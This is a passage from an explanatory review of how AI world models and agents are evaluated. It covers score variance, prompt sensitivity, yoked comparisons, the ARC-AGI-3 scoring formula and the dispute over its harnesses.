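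The untrained model's behaviour suggests why. About 63% of its steps produced no action, for example because the command was badly formed or impossible in the current state. After training, this fell to between 14% and 20%, and the share of steps spent repeating a cycle of observations and actions fell from 25% to about 2–3%. The trained models also weighed up alternative actions more often. Much of the improvement was in their skill in acting, but someone who saw only the success rates could have attributed it to a better world model.

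The study doesn't show that prediction is useless, since training on true observations gave the best success in one attempt when the list was available. The researchers also used a weak model that still had many basic skills to learn, and a stronger agent that already issued valid commands might benefit more from accurate predictions. The model trained on mismatched observations may have learned to state wrong predictions while keeping some correct knowledge that it used when acting. In ScienceWorld, a second text environment, prediction accuracy was 71.7% after training on true observations and 10.1% after training on mismatched ones, but success in one attempt was below 2% in both conditions, which left little room for a difference to appear.

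### One score, or one for each use?

Yu and colleagues conclude that a world model's score should be tied to an intended use. Visual quality may be the right measure for a model that makes videos. For a model that helps a robot plan, evaluators should check whether it predicts the effects of different actions over many steps. If another program will train inside the model, evaluators should also check whether that program can exploit the model's errors. Yu and colleagues accept simple measures of prediction but object to using them as evidence for a stronger claim.

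*ProWorld* (2026) shows that even closely related uses of a world model can need different evidence. Its model generates video of a robot at work, so that researchers can estimate a control program's success rate without running a real robot. Over 12 combinations of program and task, the estimates correlated strongly with real success rates (0.95, where 1 is perfect), which makes the model useful for choosing the best program. But the line that best fits the results is $y = 0.82x + 10.53$, where $x$ is the real success rate and $y$ is the estimate, both in percent. A program that really succeeds 10% of the time would therefore get an estimate of about 19%, and someone deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to use would need to correct for this.

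Few robot benchmarks are set up to show whether a world model improves an agent's actions. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar et al., 2026) catalogues 160 robot benchmarks. Only 11 explicitly compare robots that use a world model with robots that go straight from observations to actions, and only four turn a model's predictions into actions and score the result.

WorldTest more ambitiously aims to use a single test to measure knowledge that an agent could apply to many tasks it doesn't know about in advance. Value equivalence gives this aim some support, because a model that works for a wide enough range of goals can't have many serious errors. A general-purpose measure is therefore possible in principle, but it would have to cover far more uses than AutumnBench's three tasks.

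With so few tasks, the overall ranking depends on how much weight each one gets. Claude 4 Sonnet solved one more prediction problem and one more planning problem than o3, but o3 ranked higher overall because it did better at change detection. Someone who needed only a planner would have a slight reason to prefer Claude, although a difference of one problem could easily be due to chance. Publishing the scores for each task lets readers choose their own weights. An examiner could also rerun every test with the agent allowed to consult the true simulator. If its score rose sharply, it had probably lacked knowledge, whereas if the score barely changed, it probably had trouble using what it knew.

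## Free exploration and repeatable scores

When agents choose their own evidence, each takes a slightly different test. As in the lamp world, the difference between two agents' scores may be due to one lucky press, and their order could reverse if both took the test again.

An examiner could avoid this variation in scores by choosing the evidence each agent sees, but then the test would no longer measure how well an agent explores. The alternative is to find out how much the scores vary and why.

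### Where the variation comes from

At least six things can change an agent's score even if the rules of the environment stay the same.

| Source | Example in the lamp world |
|---|---|
| The environment's randomness | A faulty lamp lights after a press in one run and stays dark in another |
| Model sampling | A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it presses in one run and waits in the next |
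| The exploration path | A dark lamp after the first press leads the agent to ignore the button from then on |
| The prompt | One set of instructions encourages waiting and another doesn't mention it |
| The harness | The software deletes the agent's record of an early press |
| The stopping point | One agent goes to the test after a single press, another after 50 |

In AutumnBench's prediction task, these differences mostly arise before the test, because every agent steps through a recording of the same actions during the test. In change detection and planning, the agent's actions also affect the test itself.

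Not all of this variation is noise. An agent that presses at step 1 in every run is a better explorer than one that does so occasionally. Suppose an agent presses only once while exploring, at step 1 in 60% of runs and at step 3 in the others. After a press at step 1 it always answers correctly, and after a press at step 3 it guesses between two options. Its expected score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The variance of its score in a single run has two parts:

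$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \text{path}]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(\text{score} \mid \text{path})\big].$$

The total is 0.16, of which 0.06 comes from the exploration path and 0.10 from guessing.

A language model's scores can vary because of exploration or because of the test phase. To estimate each part, an examiner could save the record at the end of exploration and run the test phase several times from that point. If the answers always agreed, any variation between complete runs would have to come from exploration. This doesn't work with people, because they would remember the first test.

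### How uncertain an AutumnBench score is

Warrier and colleagues gave each model one run per problem, so each prediction or planning score rests on 43 results of 0 or 1. If each result is an independent success with probability $p$, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{43}}.$$

For a score of 30%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval covers roughly two standard errors on either side, from 16% to 44%, and the prediction scores of all five 2025 models fall inside it. Differences between models are even less certain, because both scores can be off. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Claude 4 Sonnet by 21 points in planning, which is about two standard errors of the difference, and by 14 points in prediction, which is about 1.4 standard errors.

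The 7 points combine two kinds of chance, namely which problems the designers happened to write and how each run happened to turn out. Only the second affects whether the same model would get the same score again on the same problems. If $p_i$ is the model's chance of solving problem $i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all the problems, then

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i) + \text{Var}(p_i).$$

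Three models could each average about 30% on the same 43 problems, yet their scores could vary by different amounts from one full attempt to the next. If a model has a 30% chance on every problem, its score has a standard error of 7 points. If it always solves the same 13 problems and always fails the rest, its score never changes. If it always solves 8 problems, never solves 25, and solves the other 10 half the time, the standard error is 3.7 points. One run per problem can't show which of these a real model resembles.

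Comparing two models problem by problem can be more precise than comparing their averages, because a hard problem lowers both scores. Warrier and colleagues publish the score for every problem, so readers can make this comparison.

### Changing the prompt

Warrier and colleagues also tested three models with alternative prompts, on all three tasks in eight environments. The first alternative gave more explicit instructions. For the second, they had an Anthropic prompt-improvement tool revise the first, using examples of earlier runs. The third included worked examples from the tutorial for people.

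| Prompt | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 16.7% | 17.7% |
| More explicit instructions | 16.1% | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Revised with Anthropic's tool | 6.3% | 19.2% | 17.6% |
| Tutorial examples | 14.2% | 16.7% | 22.1% |

They describe the differences as "modest", typically under 10 points, and conclude that performance depends on the models' capabilities rather than on the prompt. That description fits Gemini and o3, whose scores range over 2.5 and 6.7 points respectively, but Claude's highest score is more than four times its lowest. Claude came first of the three with the original prompt and last with the version that Anthropic's own tool produced.

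No prompt brought any model near the human score of about 90%, so the gap between people and these models doesn't depend on how the prompt is worded. But switching prompts changes scores about as much as switching models, so a ranking based on one prompt is unreliable.

The study is also too small to show that the prompt caused Claude's drop. Its score with the original prompt and the published standard deviation match six successes in 23 attempts, which suggests about one run per problem. The standard error of the difference between its best and worst scores is then about 10 points, so the 20-point drop is 1.9 standard errors. With three models and six pairs of prompts for each, there are 18 such differences, and chance could easily produce one this large. The results therefore don't show whether prompts matter a lot or a little. Warrier and colleagues recommend that future evaluations use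 several prompts and report the variation.

### Different conditions for people and models

The interface can also favour one kind of agent. People play AutumnBench in real time, so someone who stops to think for 10 seconds lets 30 to 80 steps go by. In an environment where things change by themselves, the situation may be different by the time they act. A language model, however, can reason for any length of time between steps.

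People have advantages too. They can see at a glance that a block has moved, while a model has to compare two lists of up to 625 colour names. People also solve five problems of the same type, so they can get used to the format, whereas each model starts every problem afresh. The instructions for models wrongly say that the model can see only the most recent states and should therefore keep notes. Every request includes the full history, so a model that followed this advice might needlessly copy out observations it already had.

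These differences work in opposite directions, and AutumnBench's results don't show which has the larger effect. An examiner could find out by letting some people play in turns with no clock and giving some models images instead of text. If people's scores stayed the same without the clock, time pressure would not be distorting the comparison.

### Remedies that leave the agent free to explore

The simplest remedy is to repeat each run. Twenty runs per problem, the number Warrier and colleagues collected from people, would reduce the variation between full attempts from at most 7 points to at most 1.6. Repeating runs leaves the agent free to explore but makes the evaluation more expensive. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one evaluation of a single model cost between $17,332 and $49,791, depending on the settings.

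An examiner can reduce the effect of an environment's randomness by fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Agents that take the same actions then see the same results. But reusing one seed would make the environment predictable. A faulty lamp, for example, would fail at the same steps after every reset, and an agent could memorise those steps without learning how often the lamp fails. The examiner could avoid this by giving every agent the same list of seeds and using a new seed from it for each reset, though agents that act differently would still see different things.

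AutumnBench handles randomness differently. Each of its prediction problems has exactly one option that is correct however the random events turn out. This makes scoring repeatable without restricting exploration, but it limits what the examiner can ask. For example, the examiner can't ask whether a faulty lamp will light after the next press, even though an agent that knows the lamp works 70% of the time has learned something useful.

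Keeping problems private prevents a different failure of repeatability, in which a later model scores higher because the answers were in its training data. However, it also prevents other researchers from rerunning the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes 25 public games and two private sets of 55 games each, one for testing commercial models and the other for a competition. To show how little a public score can mean, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

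Ying and colleagues propose fixed exploration budgets as a way to obtain learning curves. Under a fixed budget, the agent no longer decides when it has learned enough, and that decision is itself a sign of what it knows. A less restrictive version sets only a maximum and records how many steps each agent took. Equal step budgets also give people and models unequal thinking time. At AutumnBench's speeds, 1,000 steps give a person between two and about five and a half minutes, while a model's time is unlimited.

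### Giving agents the same evidence

A yoked comparison removes differences in evidence altogether. One learner explores freely, and another receives the record of what the first did and saw. With two agents, an examiner can test each one on both records. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | With A's record | With B's record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 40% |
| Agent B | 55% | 35% |

Both agents score 20 points higher with A's record than with B's, so A is the better explorer. Given the same record, A scores only 5 points higher than B, so the two draw conclusions about equally well. Ordinary scores would show only that A got 60% and B got 35%.

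But a record may be most useful to the learner who made it. In 2014, the psychologists Douglas Markant and Todd Gureckis compared people who chose their own examples while learning categories with yoked participants who saw the same examples in the same order. Performance depended on who had chosen the examples and on the kind of category. They attribute this to people selecting data to test their own hypotheses, which may differ from an observer's. GPT-4o and the adults in Samiei and colleagues' experiment also did worse with evidence they hadn't chosen. A lower score in a yoked test therefore doesn't always mean weaker reasoning. Giving both agents a third party's record would make both of them observers, though it might still lower one agent's score more than the other's.

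Evaluating generated worlds poses the same problem in reverse, because the quality of a generator's output depends on what its user does. *Dual Exam* (2026) describes a trial in which an agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose actions and a video generator, Seedance 2.5, produced the next view. They attempted 150 tasks of up to 20 steps and completed none. In one task, the agent had to pack a passport, medicine and a charger into a blue backpack. Partway through, the generator replaced the backpack with a smaller blue pouch, and the agent kept packing. An audit found that the generated world kept or changed things correctly in 26.6% of checks, and that the agent reacted to 9.2% of visible errors. But the failures couldn't be attributed to either model, because each one's output was the other's input.

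The researchers therefore test generators and agents separately. Generators receive a fixed sequence of actions, and agents act in environments that respond in a fixed way. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, scored 31.3 out of 100, and the best generator, GPT-Image-2, scored 21.7 on different tasks and a different scale. Separate testing makes it easier to compare agents with other agents and generators with other generators, but nobody has yet shown that the separate scores predict how well an agent and a generator will work together.

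Even a fixed script needs translation, because some generators take text commands, others keypresses and others camera paths. The text command "move forward" may correspond to several keypresses. *iWorld-Bench* uses a common code for 81 basic movements and converts it into each generator's form of input. *WorldExam* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar and also avoids scoring a generator on tasks that its controls can't express. For instance, a generator that accepts only camera movements isn't marked as failing to push an object.

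Scripts can still test whether a generator can predict how things behave. In some WorldExam cases, the script moves a character towards stairs without specifying that the character should climb them, so the generator has to infer this from the scene. But a script can't follow up on anything unexpected, whereas a person exploring the world might turn round and try a door that flickered as the character passed.

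*MultiEcho* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) removes interaction entirely. The researchers gave seven model configurations the same 16-frame clips, with versions that differed only in one physical property, such as the stiffness of a spring. They then tried to work out that property from the generated frame. Two configurations used the same generator, but one had no prompt, while the other had a description of the scene and was set to follow it more strictly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the median accuracy was 0.776 without the prompt and 0.530 with it. Giving every configuration the same clips therefore doesn't remove the effect of the settings.

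### Scoring exploration itself

Instead of controlling exploration, an examiner can score it. Warrier and colleagues measured how focused each agent's exploration became, though this didn't count towards its AutumnBench score. They calculated the entropy $H$ of the agent's recent actions, in bits, and converted it to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{2^{H} - 1}{K - 1},$$

where $K$ is the number of different actions the agent used in that period. Four actions used equally often give 1. If the agent uses one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the result is about 0.52. People's values fell faster than the models' and ended lower, which the researchers interpret as better learning. However, an agent stuck in a habit would also look focused. As with replay similarity, automatic no-ops could also exaggerate the difference between people and models.

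ARC-AGI-3 takes a more direct approach by charging for every action. Its games take place on a 64 × 64 grid with 16 colours, and nothing moves until the player acts, so people and models face no clock. The games are deterministic, which removes one source of variation. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent completes the level in $a$, its score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

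The official scoring program uses this version, according to *VISTA* (2026). The equation in the foundation's technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but the report's text also gives the maximum as 115%.

| Actions, compared with the baseline | Level score |
|---|---|
| Half as many | 1.15 |
| The same | 1.00 |
| 1.5 times as many | 0.44 |
| Twice as many | 0.25 |
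| 5 times as many | 0.04 |

The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves, which saves money and deprives the model of at most 4% of the credit for that level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this measure does not count thinking. A model can consider thousands of possible moves, and only the ones it makes count against its score.

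Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. The game's total can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes only the first four levels gets at most 10/15, or 67%, however fast it was.

The weights reduce the penalty for early exploration. If an agent takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the first two levels while trying things out, and then matches the baseline, it scores (0.25 + 0.5 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 15, or 85%. If it instead matches the baseline at first and needs twice as many actions on the last two levels, it scores 55%. The formula thus rewards an agent for experimenting early and using what it learned, and the examiner does not have to decide which actions were experiments.

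The baseline is uncertain because only ten people tried each game. For each level, it is the slightly-worse-than-middle result among those who completed it, such as the third best of four. Another group could easily have produced a different number, and squaring amplifies the difference. If $h$ were 10% higher, a model slower than the baseline would score 21% more for the same play. The baseline also excludes people who failed the level, so a score of 100% is better than typical human play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

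Penalising actions discourages the free exploration that WorldTest was designed to protect. The best strategy for a high score is to learn only what is needed to finish the level, and never try an action just to see what it does. The models aren't told how the scoring works, so they can't adopt this strategy deliberately. But a model trained to finish tasks in few steps would score better, even if it learned less about the game.

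### Which harness measures the model?

A harness is the software and prompts through which a model plays. For its official results, the ARC Prize Foundation at first ruled out any harness beyond a short common prompt, which told the model that it was playing a game and should win. Models had no tools, and their replies carried over to the next turn. The foundation was concerned that people could build their own understanding of the games into the software. A harness from researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

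The foundation also concluded from the 97.1% result that reading the grid as text isn't what holds models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, however, argues that perception matters more than planning in ARC-AGI-3. The Duke result can't settle this disagreement, because people who know a game can build hints about what to look for into the harness.

In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official set-up handicapped the model. The set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its brief notes and the record of earlier moves. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so that limit allows at most 42 frames, while a person takes about 50 actions to complete one level. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting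 them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize now reports two results, each from a different harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features built by the model's developer. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games by reasoning setting.

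| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting made almost no difference when the model used the adapter. Without the adapter, the same model's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on that setting, and it did better with no reasoning than with a little.

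The next version repeated the pattern in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), but it did so with a provider adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

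One argument for the Standard number is that every model plays under the same conditions, so a difference between two models can't come from their software. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cited the 99.9% score when it announced the model, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software.

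OpenAI defends the higher score on the grounds that it trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and that its products work this way. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The adapter contains no hints about the games, so the foundation's original objection to harnesses doesn't apply. A model can't play without software to show it the grid and pass on its moves, so neither 70.3% nor 100% measures the model alone. The Standard harness rewards the particular skill of writing good notes to oneself.

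OpenAI seems right that the adapter score is a better measure of what people can do with the model. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies, because each company's adapter is different. It is also the only one of the two that can still show much improvement. It rose by 7.6 points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the adapter score had only 0.1 of a point left to gain.

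The same question applies to AutumnBench. Unlike the original ARC-AGI-3 set-up, its software gave models their full history of actions and observations, but it didn't carry their private reasoning from one turn to the next. A model that worked out a rule without writing it down had to work it out again. Rerunning AutumnBench with the reasoning preserved would show how much of the gap between people and models comes from this setting.
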